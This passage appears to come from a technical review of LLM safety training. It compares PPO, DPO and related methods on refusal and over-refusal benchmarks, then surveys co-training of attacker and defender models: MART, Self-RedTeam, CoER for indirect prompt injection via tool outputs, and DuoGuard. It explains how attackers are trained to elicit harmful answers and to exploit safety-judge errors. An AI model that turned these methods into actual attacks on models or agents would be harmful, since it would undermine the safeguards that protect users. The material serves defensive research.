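On SafeRLHF prompts, which resemble the training data, the models trained with all four methods look reasonably safe. On DataAdvisor, the PPO and DPO models gave harmful answers to about 2% of prompts, while the KTO and ORPO models did so on more than a third. Testing only on prompts like the training data would have shown little of this difference. The DPO model was safer than the PPO model on BeaverTails, and the two were nearly equal on DataAdvisor.

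The best-of-16 results show how much PPO gained by changing the policy. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model answered safely 8.7% of the time. If that chance were the same for every prompt, about 77% of prompts would have at least one safe answer among the 16, and a perfect reward model would leave only 23% of the answers harmful. Best-of-16 actually left 74% harmful. Either the reward model often picked a harmful answer over a safe one, or the SFT model never answered some prompts safely. PPO used the same reward model and reduced harmful answers to 2.0%, so the refusals it learned on the training prompts must have carried over to the DataAdvisor prompts.

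Models trained with the two methods also refused in different ways. The judge checked whether a refusal offered warnings or alternatives and compared it with a reference answer. DPO's answers to DataAdvisor prompts were at least as good as the reference 75% of the time, against 33% for PPO, so DPO looks better for safe redirection in this experiment. PPO looks better for short answers to everyday questions. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaFarm, its answers were at least as concise as the reference 62% of the time, against 43% for DPO.

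Over-refusal is harder to assess. Almost all the trained models refused fewer than 3% of harmless prompts, but these prompts were ordinary instructions that didn't resemble harmful requests. PPO's highest rate was 5.2%, on AlpacaEval. Janiak and colleagues had also seen false refusals rise steeply when the KL divergence in PPO went above 6, so they set the KL penalty to prevent this. Their PPO results therefore come from a model tuned to avoid over-refusal, and they don't mention a similar adjustment for DPO.

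The ranking also changed with the model. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2 but left out PPO, so it can't show how PPO would have done on that model. On Qwen2, DPO gave harmful answers to 42.4% of BeaverTails prompts and 42.1% of DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 11.0% and 2.4% on LLaMA. KTO had been much worse than DPO on LLaMA but was much better on Qwen2, at 16.9% and 15.8%. The same method with the same kind of data can therefore produce a fairly safe model or an unsafe one.

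### Models that already refuse

Most developers start safety training from models that already have some safety behaviour. Niu and colleagues tested this case with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained three versions of each model with DPO, using the SafeRLHF dataset's helpfulness labels, its safety labels, or an equal mix. They trained a fourth version with the Safe RLHF method, which uses PPO. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and ALERT measure attack success, so lower scores are better, and GSM8K measures accuracy in school maths.

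| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | ALERT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.5% | 34.2% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| | DPO, helpfulness labels | 57.3% | 89.1% | 27.7% | 60.0% |
| | DPO, safety labels | 5.7% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 62.6% |
| | DPO, mixed labels | 15.6% | 23.3% | 5.2% | 63.8% |
| | Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 44.8% | 13.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 13.8% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 81.7% |
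| | DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.7% | 41.2% | 8.3% | 80.2% |
| | DPO, safety labels | 18.3% | 40.9% | 9.6% | 80.7% |
| | DPO, mixed labels | 18.7% | 41.5% | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| | Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 15.2% | 75.3% |

On Llama, the choice of labels had the largest effect. DPO with helpfulness labels removed most of the model's safety behaviour, while DPO with safety labels on the same dataset improved it. Safe RLHF made Llama less safe on all three safety tests. It made Qwen less safe on two of them and slightly safer on SORRY-Bench.

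This is the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found, but the two experiments used PPO differently. Xu and colleagues trained a single reward model on merged labels, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts the balance between a helpfulness reward and a harm cost. Xu and colleagues also started with a model that answered safely 41.6% of the time, so almost any sensible safety signal would help it, whereas the Llama model here already refused most harmful requests, so its safety had more room to decline.

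DPO hardly affected Qwen. Even the helpfulness labels, which made Llama much less safe, changed Qwen's attack success by less than 1 point on each of these tests. The theory does not predict that Qwen would resist both kinds of label. The settings in the baseline scripts may have been too weak for this model, in which case the Qwen results are poor evidence of what DPO could do with better tuning.

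Niu and colleagues also trained both models with ordinary GRPO, using Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, for the reward. Without the KL penalty, GRPO made the models much safer but significantly worse at general tasks. With beta at 0.1, it largely preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain. They report these results only in bar charts. The shared objective implies this trade-off when the reference model is itself unsafe. The results suggest that dropping the KL penalty, as some recent training runs do, may be riskier when the training data contains only safety prompts.

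None of the 14 benchmarks in this study measures over-refusal. The closest is AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of another model. DPO with safety labels kept a win rate of about 94% on both models, while Safe RLHF's fell to 53% on Llama and 57% on Qwen. Safe RLHF made the models less helpful as well as less safe, which is more likely the result of a badly fitted run than of an unfavourable trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

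### Tuning, judges and model size

PPO clearly beat DPO in one of these comparisons, about matched it in another and did worse in the third, so they don't support a general ranking. The choice of labels and how well the pairs fit the model had more consistent effects. With DPO, changing the labels lowered Llama's HarmBench attack success from 57.3% to 5.7%, and extra SFT and filtering raised the safety rate in Xu and colleagues' experiment from 55.4% to 95.8%. The gaps between PPO and a well-prepared DPO run were mostly smaller than these changes.

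Each study also gave some methods more attention than others. Xu and colleagues wanted to show that PPO could do better than its reputation, and they developed three improvements to it. For DPO on SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, they tried several batch sizes but only one learning rate. Niu and colleagues were promoting their own method and ran the others from official scripts. Janiak and colleagues had no method of their own, but they took most of their PPO settings from earlier work and tuned only the KL penalty, setting beta to 0.4. Xu and colleagues had found that PPO's dialogue score dropped sharply at 0.2. This setting could have held PPO back in the later study, although the two implementations may not be comparable.

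The studies also used different judges. Xu and colleagues used the Safe RLHF project's scoring models, Janiak and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, and Niu and colleagues used mostly GPT-4. Neuwinger and colleagues checked how much this choice matters by having two other models re-judge 5,000 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 for over-refusal, but for harmful answers it was only 0.40 with one judge and 0.46 with the other, mainly because the original judge was stricter about partly harmful answers.

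All three judges found Apertus safer on HarmBench after the full training, but they measured falls in attack success of 8.4, 13.1 and 6.5 points. A difference of a few points between methods in separate papers could therefore come entirely from the judge. Human ratings don't easily resolve this uncertainty either. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons on HH-RLHF, people preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 45% of cases and DPO's in 29%, with the rest tied, but they agreed with GPT-4's verdict only 60% of the time.

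Nearly all the safety results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Xu and colleagues' programming experiments are the only ones here that vary model size. The share of introductory problems solved went from 30.0% after SFT to 29.4% after PPO with 7 billion parameters, from 33.7% to 36.4% with 13 billion, and from 38.6% to 44.4% with 34 billion. Iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at every size, even though test cases gave it nearly perfect labels. If safety training followed the same pattern, the small models in these comparisons would understate PPO's advantage in larger models. However, programming rewards are much sparser than safety scores on short answers, and none of these studies ran the equivalent experiment on refusals.

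## Training attacker and defender together with PPO-style methods

Fixed training prompts become less useful as a model gets safer, because they draw fewer unsafe answers to correct. The model may still fail on prompts that nobody has collected. Co-training aims to generate those prompts automatically by training an *attacker*, a model that writes prompts meant to cause failures, alongside the *defender*, the model that has to answer them safely. As the defender learns to handle one kind of prompt, the attacker gets more reward by finding another.

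### Why fixed attacks go stale

Attacks that work on one version of a model often fail on the next. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested attacks produced by an automated search. In the first round these drew more harmful answers than any other attacks in the comparison, but their effect faded after a single round of safety training. The attacks shared an unusual form, so the model could learn to reject that form without learning much about harmful requests in general. Training on them made the model only a little safer on ordinary harmful prompts.

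Similarly, a defender trained against a single attacker can be unsafe against others. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) scored conversations with a toxicity model, where scores above zero count as harmful. A defender trained against one fixed attacker averaged −9.65 against that attacker, but +7.43 against an attacker from their co-training game.

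Attackers trained against a fixed defender can do poorly against other defenders. One scored +10.02 against the defender it had trained on but −6.90 against a co-trained defender. These attackers also tend to repeat themselves, because they earn the most reward by sending their most effective prompt over and over. In an earlier experiment that Ma and colleagues cite, 78% of an attacker's prompts were about stealing or killing.

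### The game

Researchers usually describe co-training as a game with two players. The attacker π_A writes a prompt x, the defender π_D writes an answer y, and a judge gives the pair a reward r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The defender tries to make the reward high and the attacker tries to make it low:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(y|x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

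The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Its natural end point is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies at which neither player could do better by changing only its own policy.

Training may never settle at an equilibrium. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, A and B, and the defender can guard against only one at a time. It scores +1 if it guards against the attack it receives and −1 otherwise. If the attacker uses A, the defender learns to guard against A, so the attacker switches to B, the defender follows, and the attacker goes back to A. At equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, but their behaviour in training matches this only when averaged over many cycles. This is why some methods keep old versions of both players, and why a convergence proof may apply only to averages.

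A defender that can guard against both attacks at once escapes the cycle. A language model's ability to do this depends on its capacity and on whether learning one defence makes it forget another.

### Early methods

Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming (MART) automates red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's failures, without using reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues, at Meta, started both the attacker and the defender from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and about 1,700 adversarial prompts written by people. In each of four rounds, the attacker wrote new prompts based on its previous successes, the defender answered them, and two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trained with SFT on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the defender on the answers that had scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

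The share of answers to held-out adversarial prompts that the safety reward model scored as unsafe fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, a relative drop of 84.7%. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or 53.7%. The human ratings are the better guide because the same reward model had selected the training examples. Helpfulness fell by 3–4% on the team's own test and barely changed on a public one.

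The attacker's own prompts drew unsafe answers 30%, 32%, 20% and 10% of the time in the four rounds. Ge and colleagues stopped there because successful attacks had become too rare to provide enough training data. SFT has this limit because it trains the attacker only on successful examples. Reinforcement learning can also use failed prompts, because its updates make them less likely.

Ma and colleagues used PPO, with a growing population of models on each side:

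1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Train a new attacker with PPO against a weighted mixture of all the defenders so far, and add it to the attackers.
3. Do the same for a new defender against the attackers.
4. Score every attacker against every defender, and calculate the equilibrium weights for this table of results.
5. Use those weights as the mixture for the next iteration.

In the example with attacks A and B, a new defender has to handle both because the mixture contains attackers of each kind. Conversations ran for three turns. The attacker's reward was the toxicity score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's.

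Distance from equilibrium is measured by *exploitability*, the total the two players could gain by each switching to its best counter-strategy. It fell from about 6.2 to 0.8 over 15 iterations, but PPO finds counter-strategies only approximately, so the true value may be higher. The success rate of the human-written opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, while the attackers' own follow-ups still worked about 10% of the time at the end. Both rates come from the toxicity model that supplied the training reward. The result is a weighted mixture of 3-billion-parameter models, which is awkward to deploy as a single assistant.

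Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained just two models, both based on Llama-2-7B, with PPO on each side. The defender trained for 200 steps, then the attacker for 400, and so on in turn. The KL penalty measured drift from each model's version in the previous round, so the reference moved with training. The attacker began as a paraphrasing model and learned to lower the judge's safety score, with a bonus R_div for prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording and meaning:

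$$\max_{\pi_D}\;\min_{\pi_A}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(y|x)}\big[\,r(x,y) - R_{\text{div}}(x)\,\big]$$

The table shows attack success rates for the resulting defenders. The first three test sets contain ordinary harmful prompts, and Salad-Bench contains adversarial prompts of types the attacker did not see in its initial training.

| Training | Anthropic red-teaming | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench |
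|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| PPO on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| Game without the variety bonus | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| Game with the variety bonus | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

The game alone improved on ordinary PPO by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, and most of the gain came with the variety bonus. The comparison does not include a model trained with PPO on a fixed but equally varied set of prompts, so it is unclear how much of the defender's improvement came from an adapting attacker and how much from variety. The main results also do not include a measure of over-refusal.

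The attackers' results are clearer evidence for co-training. Zheng and colleagues tested each attacker on three other models. An attacker trained against a fixed target succeeded 37.7% of the time on prompts based on the Anthropic set, and adding the variety bonus lowered this to 33.6%. A co-trained attacker succeeded 45.1% of the time without the bonus and 48.6% with it. Variety seems to weaken an attacker if the target is weak and fixed, but not if the target keeps improving.

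The paper also proves that this kind of game converges. After T rounds with rewards of at most 1, the most that the defender could still gain by switching is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log |\mathcal{Y}|}{T}}$$

where |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. The attacker has a matching bound. For answers of 40 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, the logarithm is 433, so getting the defender's gap below 0.1 would take about 87,000 rounds. The proof also assumes that both players start from uniform distributions and find the exact optimum in every round. It applies to the average of all the policies from the run, while the experiments test the final ones. It supports the general approach more than it supports any particular trained model.

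### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

The most developed method of this kind is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine learning conference ICML in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. This avoids keeping a second model in memory and makes the model search for its own weak points instead of adapting to an outside attacker's typical attacks.

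Training starts from 26,000 plain prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from the public WildJailbreak dataset. Half of each kind go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest. It has to make harmful prompts more likely to draw a harmful answer, and make harmless prompts look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The harmless prompts guard against over-refusal, as they do in ordinary safety training. Before writing their text, both roles write reasoning that is hidden from the opponent and the judge.

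The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels determine two reward terms. The harm term is positive for the defender if the answer is safe and negative if it is harmful. The refusal term is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The table shows the defender's reward when each term is either 1 or −1, and the attacker's reward is the negative of this.

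| Prompt | Answer | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe and responsive | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A drawback of this design, shown in the second row, is that a safe partial answer to a harmful prompt earns less than a plain refusal unless the classifier counts it as a refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion reward instead favours the partial answer.

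The reward has two further terms. The first rewards both roles for correctly separating their reasoning from their final text and penalises them for failing to do so. The second rewards the attacker if its rewritten prompt keeps the original's label, harmful or harmless, and penalises it if the label changes. Without this second term, the attacker could turn every harmless prompt into a harmful one, and the defender would see too few harmless prompts to avoid over-refusal.

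The optimiser is REINFORCE++, a critic-free method that normalises advantages across a batch, with beta at 0.01. Liu and colleagues changed it to normalise each role separately, and found this critical for a single model to learn from opposite rewards. Suppose the defender wins three games out of four, with rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2, while the attacker gets −2, −2, −2 and 2. Normalising all eight together gives every win +1 and every loss −1. The attacker's one successful prompt gets the same weight as each failure, so most of the attacker's updates make the text it wrote less likely. Normalising by role gives the successful prompt +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The defender's one loss gets −1.73, so the rare result has the largest weight in both roles.

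Reinforcement learning on these rewards alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues added SFT on 30,000 harmless examples with answers from the original model. They combined the two kinds of update at every step.

### What equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. The proof assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one at least 0, and it works by contradiction:

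1. Suppose that at equilibrium there is some prompt to which the defender gives an unsafe answer.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's reward to −1, the lowest possible.
3. The attacker can't improve on its equilibrium policy, so the defender's reward at equilibrium must already be −1.
4. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0. The defender could therefore do better by switching, which is impossible at equilibrium.

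The proof depends mostly on its assumptions. The paper states that a refusal scores zero, though any score above −1 would produce the contradiction. The proof also requires that the defender could switch to a policy of refusing everything. To connect the proof to the actual training, Liu and colleagues treat the extra reward terms as limits on which policies each player may use. One of these limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless prompts, which rules out the refuse-everything policy that step 4 relies on.

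The proof can be repaired with a defender that refuses harmful prompts and gives safe answers to harmless ones. The guarantee then depends on a model being able to tell the two apart, which over-refusal shows to be difficult. The result also covers only prompts that a permitted attacker could write.

Another gap is that the proof treats the defender as giving one fixed answer to each prompt, while language models sample their answers. For a sampling defender, the same steps show only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If good safe answers score 1 and harmful answers score −1, a defender that gave harmful answers to some prompt 10% of the time would average 0.8 on it, which satisfies the bound. The guarantee holds in full only where the best safe answer is a refusal that scores exactly 0.

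Here, "safe" means that the judge labels the answer safe. If the judge wrongly labels some harmless answers as harmful, the attacker will learn to steer the defender towards them. But when the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, which is the more dangerous error, the attacker gains nothing by finding that answer and the defender loses nothing by giving it, so co-training cannot correct the error.

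Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem does not guarantee this. Their defender's win rate on harmfulness approached 100% during training, but the benchmark results below fall far short of safety on every prompt.

### How much self-play added

The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The most useful baseline is "defender-only" training, which uses the same optimiser and judge but no attacker. The table gives attack success rates on adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and HarmBench. Both training methods include the additional SFT.

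| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Defender-only | Self-play | HarmBench: original | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 65.4% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

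Self-play beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak for every model. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play cut attack success from 74.2% to 37.2%, while defender-only training cut it to 50.5%. On HarmBench, the two methods were close, and defender-only training was slightly ahead on two models. The plain prompts that the attacker rewrites in training also come from WildJailbreak, so its adversarial prompts are probably closer than HarmBench's to those the self-play model was trained on.

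The training data raises a further doubt about the comparison. The training set contains only plain prompts, and the attacker rewrites some of them into adversarial ones. If the defender-only models trained on the plain prompts unchanged, they may never have seen an adversarial prompt during reinforcement learning. The comparison would then show the value of practising on adversarial prompts, but not of having an attacker that adapts.

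A second set of results, for Qwen2.5-14B, shows the effects of the method's parts separately. Compliance is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered, and the last column is the win rate against GPT-4o on everyday instructions.

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Compliance | Everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
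| Defender-only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Defender-only with SFT | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play with SFT | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning or SFT | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

The added SFT restored conversational quality but lost 10 points of the safety gain. The simplest version of self-play, in the last row, was safer than the full method and nearly as good at everyday instructions, though its compliance was about 2 points lower. The case for private reasoning is therefore weak for this model.

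The effect is much stronger for Llama. Without private reasoning, self-play cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to 2.4%, but the model answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious, down from 98.4%. With private reasoning it answered 85.2%, and adding SFT raised this to 93.6%. The model trained without private reasoning still answered 98.5% of the plain harmless prompts from XSTest, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed its over-refusal.

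Self-play can rebuild safety in a model that has almost none. It cut the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 74.7% to 4.8% for the Llama model without refusals. After this training, the model answered only 80.6% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

Adaptive attacks were harder to stop. Liu and colleagues tested the Qwen models against three automated attackers that respond to the target or search for weaknesses in it. On the 14B model, the success rate of an attacker that refines single prompts fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attacker that plans over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. That test covered only 50 harmful behaviours, so the drop amounts to five of them. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, which probably explains why it helped less against the multi-turn attacker.

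### What the attacker learned

Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. To find out why, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 published categories. One category accounted for 86.3% of the attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender, while no category exceeded 30% for the self-play attacker. The effective number of categories, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play.

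The attacks were only about 4% more varied than those the model wrote before any training, so self-play seems mainly to have prevented the loss of variety that normally comes with reinforcement learning. The content of the attacks did change, since the new ones were much less predictable under the untrained model, with a perplexity of 24.7 against 8.6 for its own.

Sharing one set of weights between attacker and defender has side effects. When Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker, it refused to write the attack 25.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Its safety training evidently carried over into the attacking role. Liu and colleagues argue that this matters little because Llama's defender still improved, but a defender gets less practice when its opponent refuses a quarter of the time. AdvGame's developers, who use DPO for co-training, also criticise shared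 weights. Releasing the defender also releases a trained attacker, so Liu and colleagues propose gated downloads, safety classifiers that monitor the output, and system instructions to refuse requests that resemble the attacker's.

Self-play moderately increases training time compared with defender-only training, by 44–48% on the two models timed. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 2 hours 43 minutes instead of 1 hour 51 minutes. Nearly all of the extra time comes from the attacker's turns, which add 50% more training samples. With SFT included, the two methods took about the same time on Llama, while self-play took 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B.

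### Whether the gains depend on the judge

A model trained on WildGuard's labels could learn to satisfy WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against this. First, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% for the model trained with WildGuard, and 8 of 11 safety measures improved. Second, self-play still lowered attack success in tests with adaptive attackers, where separate judges, including GPT-4o, scored the answers. Third, several other benchmarks, such as XSTest and StrongREJECT, come with their own labels.

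The adaptive tests are the most convincing of the three. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are both safety classifiers and may share blind spots, so their agreement rules out overfitting to one classifier but not to this type of classifier. The benchmark labels show whether a prompt is harmful, but refusals must be judged separately, and the paper mentions testing with a harmfulness or refusal classifier that reads the first 512 tokens of each answer. Human ratings would be the best check, as MART's gap between 84.7% and 53.7% suggests, but the paper's reply includes none.

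### CoER: agents that read untrusted text

In all these games the harm is in the defender's answer, but for an agent that uses tools, the danger may be in what it reads. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other tool output, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's request. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) applied co-training to this problem with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

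The attacker controls only the text at certain places in the tool outputs. It sees the agent's visible actions and may try several times during a task, adapting each attempt to the agent's earlier actions. Programs check the outcome, so the reward does not depend on a learned judge. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task without being compromised, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The attacker receives 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a well-formed attempt that fails.

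These rewards do not add up to a constant, so the game is *general-sum*. When an attack fails, the players' rewards total 1.05 if the agent finishes the task and −0.15 if it doesn't, so the agent can lose reward that the attacker does not gain. This discourages the agent from protecting itself by doing nothing. An agent that would finish the task unless compromised earns more on average by continuing than by giving up, as long as the chance of compromise is below 60%.

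Training has three stages:

- The attacker learns by SFT from successful attacks that larger models generated.
- Both players train with PPO, each with its own critic and its own clip range. Some games pit the current players against each other, and in others one current player faces a frozen earlier version of its opponent.
- The defender goes through SFT on 5,760 examples, which mostly show two stronger models completing tasks safely while the co-trained attackers try to interfere.

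The table compares the result with simpler training on the same base model. The fixed attacks are templates, while the adaptive ones come from a trained attacker that responds to the agent. The last column shows the share of tasks the agent completed under adaptive attack without being compromised.

| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
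| GRPO, defender only | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| PPO, defender only | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| PPO on both, current opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| PPO on both, with past opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then SFT | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The GRPO row is a clear example of stale training, because training on fixed templates halved the success of fixed attacks but had almost no effect on adaptive ones. PPO did better, and each GRPO step took seven to eight times as long as a PPO step on the same GPUs, probably because GRPO needs several full runs of each task. Critic-free methods such as GRPO usually need less compute when answers are short, so the preference for GRPO in other safety work may not apply to agents.

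Co-training alone lowered adaptive attack success by about 5 points more than defender-only PPO, to 25.8%. Only the final SFT stage brought it close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested what co-training contributed to that stage by varying the starting model and the examples separately. All four resulting models received the same amount of SFT, with the same teachers.

| Starting model | Examples collected under fixed attacks | Examples collected under co-trained attackers |
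|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained | 9.0% | 0.3% |

SFT on the original model without co-training gave a lower attack success rate than co-training alone. Co-training still helped by providing harder examples and a better starting point, and the two benefits added up. The evidence for using past opponents is weaker. In a single run, they raised safe completion from 51.7% to 54.1%, and keeping them on only one side gave results in between.

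The final model also resisted stronger attacks. When four co-trained attackers made eight attempts per task, the share of tasks with at least one success rose to 5.0%. When Zhang and colleagues froze the defender and kept training an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.6%. This second experiment is a practical test of how close the defender is to equilibrium, though it can reveal only weaknesses that this attacker can find.

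Attacks on the final model succeeded more often on AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, than on the team's own test. The success rate on AgentLAB was 14.1%. Co-training had already reduced it from 37.4% to 15.8%, so the last SFT stage lowered it by only 1.7 percentage points, though that stage made nearly all the difference on the team's own test. The attackers used in training shared the defender's base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that theirs miss.

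## Training attacker and defender together with DPO

DPO can train both players in a co-training game because it needs only two texts and a judgement of which is better. For the defender, the texts are two answers to the same prompt. For the attacker, they are two prompts, and the better prompt is the one that draws the worse answer from the defender. A fixed dataset of pairs would become outdated as the opponent changed, so the players have to keep generating new texts. This removes much of DPO's computational advantage over PPO, but training still needs neither a critic nor carefully calibrated scores.

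### A classifier as the defender

The easiest defender to train this way is a classifier. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a *guardrail* called DuoGuard, a small model that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer as safe or harmful. It covers English, French, Spanish and German. Its opponent is a generator, an uncensored model with 8 billion parameters that takes a labelled example and writes a new one, in a chosen language, that should have the same label.

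When the defender is a classifier, it outputs only a label, which can be checked against the original example's correct label without a judge. A chat model writes a whole answer, so a judge has to assess how safe and useful that answer is. Training a guardrail also can't make the chatbot less fluent or helpful, because it doesn't change the chatbot. The guardrail's equivalent of over-refusal is flagging harmless text.

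The generator's reward for a new example x̃ with correct label y is

$$r = -\log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where p is the classifier's probability. If the classifier gives the correct label a 90% chance, the reward is 0.11, and if it gives it a 10% chance, the reward is 2.30. To turn this into DPO pairs, the generator writes eight new examples from each original. Those that the classifier gets wrong are the preferred ones, and those it gets right are the rejected ones. The generator could cheat by turning a harmful example into a harmless one, so the untrained generator also rates how harmful each new example is. An example whose rating doesn't fit the original label can't be preferred. The classifier then retrains from scratch on a dataset that grows by its own mistakes.

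Deng and colleagues chose DPO over PPO for its stability and lower compute requirements. A round still took about 74 hours, with 48 spent on writing the new examples, 16 on DPO for the generator and 10 on the classifier.

The 0.5-billion-parameter version of DuoGuard had an average F1 score of 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3. F1 falls both when a classifier misses harmful text and when it flags harmless text. More than half of the gap came from one test, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and LlamaGuard 3 scored 48.5. LlamaGuard 3 scored higher on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, at 88.4 to 82.3.

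It is unclear how much the adapting generator contributed. English made up 81% of the original data, while about 86% of the new examples in the first round were in French, German and Spanish, the languages that improved most. The ablations compare DuoGuard with a classifier trained only on the original data. A fixed generator might have produced much of the same gain by supplying more examples in those three languages.

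Deng and colleagues also prove that the game converges to a Nash equilibrium if beta is large enough. Beta must be large because a weak KL penalty lets the generator change too much in response to small changes in the classifier. The experiments set beta to 0.01, which is far too small for the proof to apply. The proof requires a certain quantity to stay below 1, but at this beta it would exceed 10^90 even if the classifier always gave each label at least a 10% chance.

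### New prompts for old answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, used DPO on both sides with a chat model as the defender. They avoided the need for a judge by keeping the answers fixed. The 42,537 training prompts from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data each come with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the attacker changes only the prompt. It writes eight versions of each one, and every version x′ gets the score

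$$R(x') = \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x')}{\pi(y_w|x')} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x')}$$

The score is high if the new prompt makes the defender favour the rejected answer y_l, with a deduction if the reference model favours it too. If the logarithm is 3 for the defender and 5 for the reference model, and α is 0.2, the score is 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions of the prompt become the attacker's next preference pair. The defender then trains on the highest-scoring version with the original two answers.

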